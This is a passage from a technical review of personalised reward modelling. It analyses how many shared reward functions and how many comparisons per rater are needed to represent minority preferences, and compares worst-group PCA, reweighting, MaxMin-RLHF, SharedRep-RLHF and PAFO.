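At rank 1, the best compromise is a mixture of the first and third functions, which explains 16/7 units of each group's 5 units of variation. At rank 2, it consists of the first function and a mixture of the other two, weighted heavily towards the third. Pooled fitting explains less of the minority's variation than even the rank-1 compromise until it reaches rank 3. The delay would be longer if the majority's preferences had a long tail. In the earlier illustration with α = 1, a basis fitted to the worst-off group could include part of a 5% group's direction from rank 1, while pooled fitting would reach it only at about rank 20.

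### A simulation with one, four and eight subgroups

Gourabathina and colleagues tested how much rank a model needs as the number of minority subgroups grows. Their simulation used classifiers instead of raters. Each example has a correct label of 0 or 1. A single feature almost completely determines the label for the 1,000 majority examples. Each minority subgroup has 150 examples, and their labels depend on a feature that matters to no other group. They first trained a classifier on the majority alone, so its accuracy on the minority subgroups was close to chance.

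They then corrected the classifier along a limited number of directions, which they chose with their method of giving more weight to badly predicted examples. They repeated the simulation with 40 random seeds.

| Minority subgroups | Effect of rank on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rises from about 50% to about 80% at rank 1, then levels off |
| 4 | Rises up to rank 4, then levels off |
| 8 | Continues to rise up to rank 8 |

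This agrees with the formula for exact representation. The subgroups' features don't overlap, so each subgroup adds one dimension. But the researchers built the data this way, so the result doesn't show that real minorities need one dimension each. If two subgroups depended on the same feature, one added dimension could represent both.

When the researchers used ordinary PCA to choose the directions, the correction brought little or no improvement at any rank they tried. This is because the majority examples contained noise features, with a variance of 0.25, that don't help predict labels. Each contributes about 1,000 × 0.25 = 250 to the total squared variation, while a subgroup's feature contributes about 150 × 1 = 150. PCA ranks directions by this contribution, so it puts every noise feature ahead of every subgroup's feature. With 15 noise features in the one-subgroup simulation, the subgroup's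 feature came last of 17 directions.

The weighting reverses this order. An example whose correct label the classifier gives a probability of 50% has about 55 times the weight of one it predicts with certainty. If the classifier were certain about every majority example and gave 50% to the correct label of every example in the single subgroup, the subgroup's share of the total weight would rise from 13% to about 89%.

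Gourabathina and colleagues also compared the two ways of choosing directions at the same rank on four real datasets. Their weighted directions gave higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary PCA on all four, by 1.3 to 17.4 percentage points. On a dataset of online comments, ordinary PCA did worse than random directions (54% against 60%). A basis can therefore have enough directions but still have the wrong ones.

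The classifier in the simulation applies the same correction to everyone, while a reward basis needs a separate weight for every rater on each added function. The correct label in the simulation is also often predictable from the subgroup's feature, whereas raters who share a preference may still choose inconsistently. The simulation supports the claim that rank must increase with the number of separate minority directions, but a developer can't use it to find out how many such directions a population of raters has.

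### Bases that do not nest

Each pooled PCA basis contains the smaller ones, so a developer can fit one large basis and compare ranks by dropping functions from the end. Matakos and colleagues point out that bases fitted to the worst-off group are not nested in this way.

In the worked example, the best rank-1 compromise mixes the first and third functions and gives no weight to the second. The rank-2 compromise can't reproduce that mixture because, although it contains the first function, it includes the third only in a fixed mixture with the second. Moving from rank 1 to rank 2 reduces the average error of both groups, but a rater whose rewards lay exactly along the rank-1 function would go from having no error to having about 9% of their variation missing.

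Matakos and colleagues restore nesting by choosing one function at a time. For each group, they calculate a candidate function's shortfall, which is how much less variance it explains than the best single function for that group. They choose the function whose largest shortfall across groups is smallest, remove its direction from the data and repeat. Each added function leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so a developer can compute the sequence once and then decide where to stop.

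In the worked example, this method gives the same rank-1 basis as the best compromise. The second basis function completes the space spanned by the first and third reward functions, leaving an error of 1 for the majority and none for the minority. The worst-group error at rank 2 is 1, compared with 0.8 for the best compromise and 4 for pooled fitting. Nesting adds 0.2 to this error, much less than the method's improvement over pooled fitting.

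The two groups' errors also become unequal. Matakos and colleagues show that this can happen whenever a method keeps its earlier functions, and that equal reconstruction error or equal regret may then be impossible at the next rank. With two groups, their method guarantees that both have the same total shortfall, summed over all the steps. But that total can be a poor guide to the final fit. In the worked example, it is 1.71 for both groups at rank 2, although one group has no error left.

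For two groups, the method finds the best function at each step. For more groups it is a heuristic, but in tests with three and four groups the results were close to a theoretical limit on how good each step could be. Finding eight functions for COMPAS took 0.7 seconds, compared with 143 seconds for the semidefinite method of Tantipongpipat and colleagues. The comparison of accuracy at lower ranks is less informative, because Matakos and colleagues truncated the competing methods' larger bases instead of refitting them at each rank, which puts methods without nested bases at a disadvantage.

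Choosing functions one at a time fixes the first before considering the second. *Nested subspace learning with flags* (2025) describes a method that instead optimises all the levels together. The user lists the ranks of interest, and the method searches for the sequence of nested spaces, called a flag, that does best across those ranks. The paper applies this to problems such as robust subspace recovery and spectral clustering, not to worst-group fit, but a developer comparing a short list of ranks could use the same idea.

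Existing reward models also don't always guarantee nesting. PCA does for squared error on a complete table, but LoRe and PReF fit comparisons by maximum likelihood, and their best basis at rank 7 may not contain their best basis at rank 6. The simplest way to add a function for a minority without changing the rewards of raters whom the basis already fits well is to freeze the existing functions and those raters' weights on them. The developer then fits only the new function and weights for the raters who need it.

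## What added rank costs in data and accuracy

Adding a function to the basis means estimating its coefficients, which all raters share, and each rater's weight on it. Comparisons from many raters help to estimate the coefficients, but each rater's weight has to be estimated from that rater's comparisons alone. Recruiting more raters therefore makes the function more accurate but does little to improve any one rater's weights.

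### Estimating a rater's weights

Suppose the developer already knows the basis exactly, the basis can express the rater's reward function, and maximum likelihood fits the K weights to m comparisons. Let w be the true weights, ŵ the fitted ones and H the curvature of the expected log loss at w, for a single comparison. Near w the loss rises quadratically, so errors in the weights add about ½(ŵ − w)ᵀH(ŵ − w) to it. When m is large, the fitted weights scatter around the true ones with covariance H⁻¹/m. The average excess loss on a new comparison is then

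```
½ · trace( H · H⁻¹/m )  =  K/(2m) nats
```

H cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on how consistently the rater chooses or how much the functions overlap. (AIC's penalty of one nat per parameter comes from the same calculation: half a nat for this loss on new data and half for overfitting the training data.)

With eight functions, the excess loss is about 0.27 nats for a rater with 15 comparisons and 0.018 nats for one with 225. Guessing has a total loss of 0.69 nats. The gain from personal weights can be smaller than the excess loss. For example, raising accuracy from 50% to 70%, with equal confidence in every prediction, lowers the loss by only 0.082 nats. With that gain, eight functions need about 49 comparisons per rater before they do better than guessing.

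The formula is reliable only when the number of comparisons per rater, m, is much larger than the number of functions, K. If some mixture of the functions fits all of a rater's comparisons perfectly, maximum likelihood has no finite solution, because scaling up the weights always increases the likelihood. A single wrong prediction can then produce an arbitrarily large loss. Even if a rater chooses at random, a perfect fit to 15 comparisons exists about 60% of the time with eight functions and 3% of the time with four.

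A ridge penalty prevents this and lowers the cost. Suppose that raters' weights on a function vary around a common mean with variance τ², and that h is the curvature of the loss for that function. Shrinking each fitted weight towards the mean by the best amount reduces the cost per function from 1/(2m) to

```
1 / (2(m + m₀)),   where m₀ = 1/(h τ²)
```

The penalty reduces the average loss as much as m₀ extra comparisons from each rater would. Giving everyone the mean weight would add 1/(2m₀) to the loss, which is always more than penalized personal weights add. So if the developer knows the function and tunes the penalty well, personal weights on that function lower the average loss however few comparisons each rater supplies. Without a penalty, personal weights lower the loss only when m exceeds m₀.

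### Estimating the functions

The same approximation extends to the whole model. With N raters, m comparisons from each and D coefficients per function, the average excess loss is about

```
(K / 2m) · (1 + D/N)
```

The 1 comes from the rater weights and D/N from the functions, so the weights add more to the cost once there are more raters than coefficients per function. LoRe's 4,096 coefficients per function would be too many for most datasets, but a ridge penalty can reduce their effective number. The table assumes 300 effective coefficients and gives the cost of one added function in nats.

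| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Cost of estimating the function | Cost of estimating the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 200 | 225 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 0.003 | 0.033 |

The last two rows both have 45,000 comparisons in total. Estimating the function adds the same error in both, but estimating the weight adds 15 times as much error in the row with 3,000 people as in the other.

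### Bounds on the error

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require a large sample. They assume that raters are random draws from the population, and they cap the log loss and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. For one fixed model, the gap between its loss on the training data and its loss in the population is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

```
(1/3N) · [ g + √( g² + 18 g N (A/m + B) ) ],   where g = ln(2/δ)
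```

A is the average variance of the loss within a rater, and B is the variance of the average loss across raters. More comparisons per rater shrink A/m but don't change B.

For example, if A = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.029 with 200 raters and 15 comparisons each. Unlimited comparisons from the same 200 people would lower it only to 0.026, while spreading the original 3,000 comparisons over 3,000 people would lower it to 0.012. For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest with one comparison per rater. But one comparison can't determine a rater's K weights, so a developer who wants personal rewards needs considerably more comparisons from each rater.

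Training picks the best-fitting model from a class, so a second bound adds a term for the size of that class, measured by the number of models needed to closely approximate all the others. A larger basis makes the class bigger, but only the logarithm of its size enters the bound. A larger basis can also lower the best loss that any model in the class achieves. If all users agree, personal parameters bring no gain and can only loosen the bound. Barreto and colleagues don't calculate the size of the class for a given K, so a developer can't use their result to choose a rank.

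Other results do show how the required data grow with rank. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents each user's reward model by a d₁ × d₂ matrix. This matrix is a common starting matrix plus the product of a shared d₁ × K matrix and a personal K × d₂ matrix. When the reward is linear and d₂ = 1, this is the factorised model with D = d₁.

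They build on two analyses from 2024 that assume a true shared representation exists. Zhong and colleagues studied rewards that are linear in such a representation, and Park and colleagues allowed the representation itself to be nonlinear. Leaving out logarithms, and holding the strength of the shared directions fixed, the comparisons that each user must supply for a given accuracy grow in proportion to these quantities:

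| Model | Comparisons per user |
|---|---|
| A separate full model for each user | d₁d₂ |
| Shared and personal matrices (Liu and colleagues) | K(d₁/N + d₂) |
| Shared representation and K personal weights (Park and colleagues, as Liu and colleagues restate it) | K(d₁/N + 1) |

Park and colleagues' result has the same form as the approximation above, so the number of comparisons required again grows in proportion to K. Personal matrices need much more data because they require estimating Kd₂ numbers per user instead of K.

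Liu and colleagues don't need to assume that a true shared representation exists, but their bound then includes errors that more comparisons can't remove. They train a language model on the estimated reward of user i and bound how much true reward that user loses. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is

```
√( K(d₁ + N d₂)/(N m ν)  +  K d₂/m  +  (1/ν)·√(T/N)  +  b_i )
```

Here T/N is the average reconstruction error, and b_i is user i's reconstruction error under the best basis of rank K. The bound on the average across users does not include b_i. In the worked example from the background section, at rank 2, b_i averages 4 for minority raters and zero for the majority.

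The remaining quantity, ν, is the average squared strength of the weakest direction in the basis. Adding a weak direction lowers ν and so raises K/ν. In the worked example, ν falls from 3.7 to 0.9 to 0.4 as the rank rises from 1 to 3, so K/ν rises about 28-fold, compared with threefold if ν had stayed constant. This is an upper bound, and real errors may grow more slowly.

The proof also assumes smooth, bounded rewards and an equal number of comparisons from every user. The experiment used the five most active labellers of Reddit summaries, with 5,373 training comparisons each. The best version of the new method correctly predicted 74.65% of held-out choices, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. Fitting eight linear weights would add less than 0.001 nats to the loss for raters this active, so the experiment provides no evidence about people who answer 15 questions.

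The number of comparisons also doesn't fully measure how much information the data contain about a direction. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the rewards of many agents from their actions. They assume that the log-odds of the agents' actions, not their rewards, are mixtures of K shared functions. (The two assumptions coincide for a single choice between two answers, because the Bradley-Terry model makes the log-odds equal to the reward difference.) Their error bound grows with the square root of K and is inversely proportional to a coverage constant, which is small when the data contain little information about some direction.

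To test this, Tran and colleagues deleted observations from the simulated agents who contributed most to one direction in certain situations. Errors along that direction grew much more than when they deleted the same number of observations without targeting it. This suggests that a minority direction in a reward basis needs comparisons from people who care about it, on the kinds of prompts where it affects their choices, and that extra comparisons from the majority are a poor substitute.

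### Experiments with 8 to 128 functions

Barreto and colleagues measured how many comparisons a new user needs. They trained a basis of 32 functions on 60 simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or its share of adjectives. They then fitted weights for 500 new users and tested how well the model predicted those users' choices.

| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy |
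|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single reward function for everyone predicted 62.6%. Personal weights were therefore worse than none for users with five comparisons or fewer, and better for users with ten. (The result for 30 comparisons is uncertain by about 8 points either way.)

The K/(2m) formula predicts an excess loss of 1.6 nats for 32 functions and ten comparisons, more than twice the loss from guessing. This is far too high here, probably because the researchers fitted the weights with a few small gradient steps, which works much like a penalty. Learning the functions from raters who disagree also helped. When the researchers instead fitted new users' weights to 1,024 features learned by a single-reward model, ten comparisons gave an accuracy of only 62.9%.

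An earlier version of the paper describes tests of bases of 8, 32 and 128 functions on raters whose preferences depended on four features. It reports accuracies between 80% and 90% for new users when the features were simple properties of the text. A basis can therefore be much larger than necessary without ruining its predictions, at least when training data are plentiful. In the later experiment with 60 raters, training used about 3,200 labelled comparisons per rater, while the median participant in PRISM supplied 19.

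The researchers also varied the number of training raters from 20 to 100, keeping the comparisons per rater roughly constant. With more raters, the model fitted the training raters less well but gained more from adapting to new users. A larger group may force the functions to represent common preferences instead of the habits of a few people, which would explain both results.

### Who bears the cost of a minority direction

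Majority raters have a true weight of zero on a function that only the minority uses. Their fitted weights still won't be exactly zero, so each majority rater's loss rises by 1/(2m). A minority rater's loss rises by the same amount, but also falls by some gain G because the model can now express that rater's preference. If the minority has a share π of raters and the developer knows the function exactly, the break-even points are

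```
for a minority rater:     G > 1/(2m),     so   m > 1/(2G)
for the average rater:   πG > 1/(2m),     so   m > 1/(2πG)
```

Suppose the function raises accuracy for the minority from 50% to 70%, so that G is 0.082 nats. Each minority rater then benefits once every rater supplies more than about six comparisons. If the minority is 10% of raters, average fit improves only above 61 comparisons per rater. Between these two thresholds, choosing the rank by held-out average fit excludes a function that would help the minority. If the function raises the minority's accuracy only to 60%, G is 0.020 and the thresholds are 25 and 248.

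The developer also has to estimate the function, and the minority bears nearly all of this cost. Errors in the coefficients harm only the raters who use the function, and only those raters' comparisons help to correct them. With M minority raters and D effective coefficients, a minority rater benefits when

```
m > (1 + D/M) / (2G),   or in total   M·m > (M + D) / (2G)
```

For D = 300, the number of comparisons that each minority rater must supply is roughly:

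| Minority raters | Function predicts 60% of their choices | Function predicts 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 397 | 97 |
| 200 | 62 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 29 | 7 |

In the 70% column, 20 people need about 1,940 comparisons in total. This requirement depends on the number of minority raters, not their share of the population, so recruiting more of them lowers it even if the majority grows just as fast. The calculation assumes that fitting has found the direction, which is not guaranteed for a small group.

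### The minority's error as rank grows

Minority raters also need weights for the functions that come before their own. Consider the earlier case in which the majority's preferences decline slowly in strength and the direction of a 10% minority enters the basis tenth. As an illustration, suppose the minority has no use for the first nine functions and that the developer knows every function exactly. If the tenth raises accuracy from 50% to 70%, the log loss for a minority rater is:

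| Rank K | 67 comparisons per rater | 225 comparisons per rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 9 | 0.760 | 0.713 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 0.633 |
| 20 | 0.760 | 0.655 |
| 40 | 0.909 | 0.700 |

The loss rises slowly over the first nine functions, falls sharply at the tenth and then rises again. With 67 comparisons (the median in Community Alignment), rank 10 is barely better than guessing and rank 12 is worse. With 225 comparisons, every rank from 10 to 37 is better than guessing.

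A minority rater now needs about 61 comparisons to benefit from the basis, instead of six, because all ten weights add noise. A 5% group's direction would enter the basis twentieth, and its members would need about 122 comparisons. If the majority's preference directions declined in importance faster, so that the 10% group's direction entered fourth, its members would need only 24. A developer can avoid most of these extra comparisons by fitting only the weights a rater needs, but must know which those are.

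A penalty tuned on all raters helps the majority more than the minority. Nine in ten raters give no weight to the minority's function, so weights on it vary little across the population and the best common penalty is strong. In the 70% example, m₀ is about 61 for a 10% group. The penalty shrinks a minority rater's weight to about 20% of its true size with 15 comparisons and 52% with 67. The table gives the excess loss from this one function, in nats, using the same quadratic approximation as before.

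| Comparisons per rater | Group | Function left out | No penalty | Common penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Minority | 0.082 | 0.033 | 0.054 |
| 15 | Majority | 0 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| 67 | Minority | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| 67 | Majority | 0 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

With 15 comparisons and no penalty, adding the function raises the average excess loss from 0.008 to 0.033. With the common penalty, adding it lowers the average to 0.007, so the function would pass even the average-fit rule. But the minority then gets only about a third of the possible gain.

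### Is an unreliable reward better than none?

The extra data needed and the accuracy lost are arguably small compared with the harm to raters whose preferences the basis can't represent. With 67 comparisons and a common penalty, the added function makes predictions 0.002 nats worse for a majority rater and 0.061 nats better for a minority rater. A minority rater with too few comparisons can also answer more questions, which wouldn't help if the basis lacked the function.

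Barreto and colleagues' earlier version offers some support. They used eight published reward models as raters and kept only the comparisons on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. They held out each model in turn, trained a basis on the other seven and fitted weights for the one held out. Given enough comparisons, the personal weights matched or beat a single reward function for all eight, including three whose preferences were in the minority. The researchers suggest that a shared basis could protect such preferences.

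The argument against adding rank is that a reward function with badly estimated weights doesn't represent anyone. Suppose a minority rater compares 15 pairs of answers that all differ equally on the minority's function, and that the function correctly predicts 60% of this rater's choices. The fitted weight then has a 21% chance of having the wrong sign, compared with 5% if the function predicts 70% of choices. A rater whose weight has the wrong sign would get a model that favours the opposite of what they want, which is worse for them than a model that ignores this preference. Penalizing large weights makes the mistaken weight smaller but doesn't correct its sign.

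The two arguments are about different decisions. The decision to include a function depends on how well the minority's combined comparisons can determine it, and the decision to use it for a particular person depends on how many comparisons that person has supplied. A developer can add the function, start every new user at the population's average weight on it, and move away from that average only as the user's comparisons accumulate. Until then, minority users get roughly the rewards they would have had without the function.

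## Adding rank or reweighting groups at the same rank

A basis may fit a minority badly because it has too few functions to represent everyone's preferences. Or it may have enough functions, but the majority's data mostly determined them when all raters were fitted together. In that case, the developer could keep the rank K fixed and weight the minority's data more heavily when fitting the basis.

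Unlike adding rank, reweighting groups doesn't require estimating more weights per rater from the few comparisons each one provides. But at a fixed rank, moving the basis closer to the minority usually moves it away from other raters.

### The best compromise with two functions

In the worked example from the background section, pooled fitting at rank 2 keeps the first and second functions. The majority then has an error of 0 and the minority an error of 4. Both groups use the first function, so a compromise should keep it and replace the second with a mixture of the second and third. If c is the squared coefficient of the second function in that mixture and 1 − c that of the third, the errors are

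```
majority error = 1 − c
minority error = 4c
```

Pooled fitting sets c = 1. The two errors are equal when 1 − c = 4c, which gives c = 0.2 and an error of 0.8 for each group.

No other pair of functions has a smaller worst-group error. If we weight the majority's error by 0.8 and the minority's by 0.2, the weighted second moments are 3.4, 0.8 and 0.8, so any basis of rank 2 leaves a weighted average error of at least 0.8. The larger of the two errors can't be below that average.

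| Fit | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 2, pooled | 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Rank 2, minority counted more than 2.25 times | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Rank 2, worst-case | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rank 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the effect of multiplying the minority's influence in ordinary PCA. Nothing changes up to a factor of 2.25. Above that factor, the third function replaces the second, and the majority has the larger error.

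The compromise also causes errors that don't show up in the averages. For a majority rater with a weight of 1 on the second function, the closest reward the compromise can express has a weight of 0.2 on that function and 0.4 on the third, which this rater doesn't care about. When two answers differ by one unit on the third function alone, the model predicts that the rater will prefer the higher-scoring one 60% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. A rank 3 model avoids this error.

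Whether rank 3 is better overall depends on how much error each function adds through noisy estimates. If each adds n to everyone's error, the worst-group error is 0.8 + 2n for the compromise and 3n for rank 3, so rank 3 is better for the worst-off group when n is below 0.8. With n = 0.5, as assumed in the background section, the error is 1.8 for the compromise and 1.5 for rank 3.

### A small penalty on the largest regret

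A developer doesn't have to choose between the pooled fit and the full compromise. Xu and colleagues minimise

```
average error + λ · (largest regret of any group)
```

With λ = 0 this is pooled PCA, and as λ grows the solution approaches the basis with the smallest worst-group regret. They prove that, if there is a gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped, the solution is ordinary PCA with adjusted group weights:

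```
weight of group g = (q_g + λ α_g) / (1 + λ)
```

Here q_g is the group's original weight. The α_g are non-negative and sum to one, and only groups with the largest regret can have a positive α_g. A computer can find the α_g by repeatedly running PCA with trial weights, calculating every group's regret, and moving weight towards the groups with the most regret.

The compromise in the worked example has no such gap, because its second and third moments are both 0.8. Every mixture of those two functions is then equally good under ordinary PCA, so PCA can't identify the one with c = 0.2 and the developer has to solve the penalised problem directly.

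Their second theorem concerns small penalties. Near λ = 0,

```
fall in the largest regret  ≈ 2ζλ
rise in the average error   ≈ ζλ²
```

where ζ is a constant that depends on the groups' second moments. Halving the penalty halves the gain but quarters the cost, so the first small improvement for the worst-off group is almost free. This happens because pooled PCA already minimises the average error. A slight rotation of the basis away from a minimum hardly changes the average, but it can change one group's regret in proportion to the rotation.

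The theorem requires the same kind of gap in the original pooled matrix. The gain is first-order only if ζ is positive. When a single group has the largest regret,

```
ζ = Σ over kept i, dropped j of  (u_j · Σ_g u_i)² / (μ_i − μ_j)
```

where Σ_g is that group's second-moment matrix and u and μ are the pooled eigenvectors and eigenvalues. For raters, ζ is positive when the minority's weights on a missing direction tend to go together with its weights on directions that the basis already has.

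A variation on the worked example shows the effect. Suppose every minority rater's weights on the first and third functions have the same sign, so that those who like the first also like the third. At rank 2, the errors are then:

| Penalty λ | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 0.388 |
| 0.05 | 3.60 | 0.392 |
| 0.1 | 3.43 | 0.404 |

Doubling the penalty roughly doubles the minority's gain and quadruples the loss in average fit. But the minority still has an error of 3.43 out of 5, so the improvement that is possible with little loss in average fit does very little to fix the minority's poor fit.

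In the original example, the signs are random and ζ is zero. Xu and colleagues prove that in this case a small enough penalty doesn't change the solution. With these numbers, the pooled basis stays optimal until λ reaches 0.125. Above that, the solution jumps to the compromise, and the average error doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. A developer who tried only small penalties would wrongly conclude that reweighting can't help this minority.

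### Measured trade-offs

Xu and colleagues simulated three groups with weights of 60%, 25% and 15%, and fitted two dimensions. With 30 variables and 550 observations, a penalty of 0.5 lowered the largest regret by 41%, from 6.98 to 4.13, and raised the average error by 0.79, or about 2%. With 200 variables and the same number of observations, the largest regret fell by only 25.5%, and the rise in average error was twice as large. Tripling the sample raised the reduction in regret to 39%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on estimating each group's second moments well.

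They also used activity records from 6,055 people who wore wrist monitors in a US health survey. Each record gives a person's average movement in each of the day's 288 five-minute intervals. They divided people into four age groups, fitted two dimensions, and tested the result on held-out people in 30 random splits.

With a penalty of 0.1, the largest regret fell by a median of 18.5%, while the average reconstruction error rose by only 0.05%. The largest regret fell in 29 of the 30 splits. Participants aged 6 to 17 had the largest regret under ordinary PCA. Their regret fell from about 291 to 237, while that of each of the other three age groups rose by around 20.

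The researchers repeated the analysis at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the same penalty lowered the largest regret by 11% to 19%. Under ordinary PCA, the largest regret was 243 at rank 1, 291 at rank 2, 415 at rank 3 and 381 at rank 5. Since the benchmark for regret changes with rank, these figures can't show whether a third dimension would have helped the youngest group more than the penalty did.

Optimising only for the worst group reduces average fit more. Fries and colleagues analysed daily measurements of carbon dioxide, water vapour and energy exchanged between ecosystems and the atmosphere. They treated climate regions as groups, fitted two dimensions to five regions, and minimised the largest normalised regret. Over 20 choices of regions, the share of variance explained in the worst region rose by a median of 25.6% compared with pooled PCA, while the average over the fitted regions fell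 by 7.5%. In regions left out of the fit, the worst case improved by 16.6%.

These are relative changes, so a gain of 25.6% would raise the variance explained in a region from 40% to about 50%. The loss looks far larger than in the activity data, but the two studies measure different things, and Xu and colleagues' penalty of 0.1 is far from giving a worst-case fit. Both studies show that reweighting often helps a badly fitted group, but because they kept the rank at two while comparing methods, they don't show whether it helps more than an extra dimension would.

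### Tables with missing entries

PCA needs a complete table, but a typical rater has judged only a small fraction of the answers. Fries and colleagues therefore extend the worst-case idea to matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table from some of its entries. They approximate each group's table as the product of two smaller ones:

```
X_g ≈ L_g · Rᵀ
```

All groups share R, and L_g has one row of K numbers for each member of group g. In a reward basis, R would hold the shared reward functions' scores for each answer, and L_g would hold the rater weights. The method minimises the largest error of any group instead of the average error on the observed entries. For a new group, the developer keeps R and estimates only the members' rows of L from the entries those members have supplied.

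Fries and colleagues prove that R is close to the best possible for the worst mixture of the original groups, but only if those groups' tables are complete, which is rare in rater data. The new group's table can still have gaps.

Their setup also assumes that entries go missing independently of their values and in the same way for every group. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so which entries are missing probably depends on what they care about.

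For a reward model, the natural equivalent is to multiply each rater's term in the LoRe objective by a group weight v_g. This affects only the shared functions, because once they are fixed, each rater's weights are chosen to minimize that rater's own term, and multiplying the term by a constant doesn't move its minimum. The PCA theorems don't cover this objective, but the developer can still shift group weight towards the groups with the largest error.

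### SharedRep-RLHF and MaxMin-RLHF

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known worst-case method in preference learning. It fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons, then trains the language model to raise the reward for whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

However, a small group's reward model is trained on little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an experiment with film reviews in which a majority prefers positive reviews and a minority prefers concise ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the two groups about equally well only once the minority made up roughly 20% of the data.

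Their alternative gives group u the reward function B w_u, where B contains K shared functions and w_u holds the group's K weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. All raters in a group share the same weights. Their method fits B to all comparisons together, without extra weight for small groups, and applies the worst-case objective only afterwards, when training the language model.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the methods on simulated groups. For film reviews, the majority wants concise text and the minority wants text that is mostly positive but also concise. For school mathematics problems, both groups give some weight to correct answers, but the majority prefers short solutions and the minority prefers ones that proceed through guiding questions. The table shows the average score of each model's answers under the minority's true reward function. Training on the true rewards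 gives 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep (K = 2) | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep (K = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. On the mathematics problems, separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%. MaxMin-RLHF scored lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, although more data should have helped it. Differences between training runs may therefore explain some of these results.

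The extended version of the paper, *SharedRep-RLHF* by Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), varies K and reports that K = 32 gave the minority its highest scores on film reviews. They chose K = 2 instead because it balanced the two groups' scores and had the highest win rates against the model trained on true rewards. On mathematics, K made little difference with a 5% minority. With a 10% minority, K = 8 did best, though K = 16 did about as well.

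These tests provide little evidence about whether a minority needs more rank. They include only two groups, and K = 2 is always enough to express two reward functions. Raising K from 2 to 32 can therefore change how training proceeds, but not whether the basis can represent both groups' preferences.

The same fact raises doubts about the theoretical explanation for the gains. Mukherjee and colleagues give an error bound for every group that shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, even if the group supplies few. But with two groups and K = 2, B can hold one function for each group. In the linear model the theory assumes, the best joint fit is then the same as two separate fits, so the minority's error still depends on its own comparisons. The improvement in the experiments must come from something else, perhaps training a common layer on everyone's data for a limited time.

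A third experiment, on dialogues, was less favourable. The majority mostly wanted harmless answers, and the minority wanted only helpful ones. Mukherjee and colleagues report that, with a 1% minority, sharing raised the minority's score from −0.04 to 0.02 but lowered the majority's from −0.12 to −0.33. Because the majority had the lower scores, the shared model was worse than the separate ones by the worst-group standard.

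### One model trained from two specialists

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO* (Pareto Fairness Optimization), try to improve a minority's predictions without harming the majority's. Their reward model has no shared basis. It is a language model that receives a learned vector for each user and a few of that user's past choices. Training has three stages:

1. Train the model on everyone's comparisons. The majority dominates these data, so this model serves as the majority's specialist.
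2. Continue training a copy on a minority group's comparisons to produce a specialist for that group.
3. Start from a minority specialist and train on all the data again. For each comparison, the model learns to reproduce the reward difference predicted by the specialist for that user's group, as well as the user's actual choice.

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of others. Training requires group labels, but using the final model does not.

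The researchers tested PAFO on simulated users in two datasets, PersonalLLM and DSP. In PersonalLLM, they created 100 users, nearly all of whom follow one of the ten reward models, and defined the minority as the 15% whose choices matched the other users' least often. In DSP, 500 users each prefer one of five writing styles. Three of the styles have 5% of users each, and these users form the minority. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly.

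| Model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward function for all | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Personalised | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Personalised, minority upweighted | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

PAFO improved on the personalised model for both groups in both datasets. On DSP, upweighting the minority raised its accuracy by 3 points and lowered the majority's by 2, while PAFO raised the minority's by almost 5 without lowering the majority's. This is good evidence that improving accuracy for a minority doesn't require reducing it for the majority.

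Zhao and colleagues' comparison of PAFO with an upweighted model is weaker evidence against reweighting. They tried only weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and among those that improved fairness they reported the one that was best for the majority. A weight of 1.3 raises a 15% minority's share of the total weight to just under 19%. The same weights would have had no effect in the worked example, where the minority needs a weight above 2.25. The minority in PersonalLLM also has only 300 test comparisons, and PAFO predicted five more of them correctly than the upweighted model did.

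PAFO also loses most of the specialists' accuracy gain for the minority. On PersonalLLM, the specialist is 16 points more accurate than the personalised model, and PAFO keeps about 5 of those points. A larger model might keep more, but the experiments don't test this because they don't vary rank in any sense. The researchers train with low-rank adaptation, which restricts changes to the language model's parameters to matrices of a chosen rank, here fixed at 8. This rank limits how far training can change the model and is not the number of shared reward functions.

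### A test that separates the remedies

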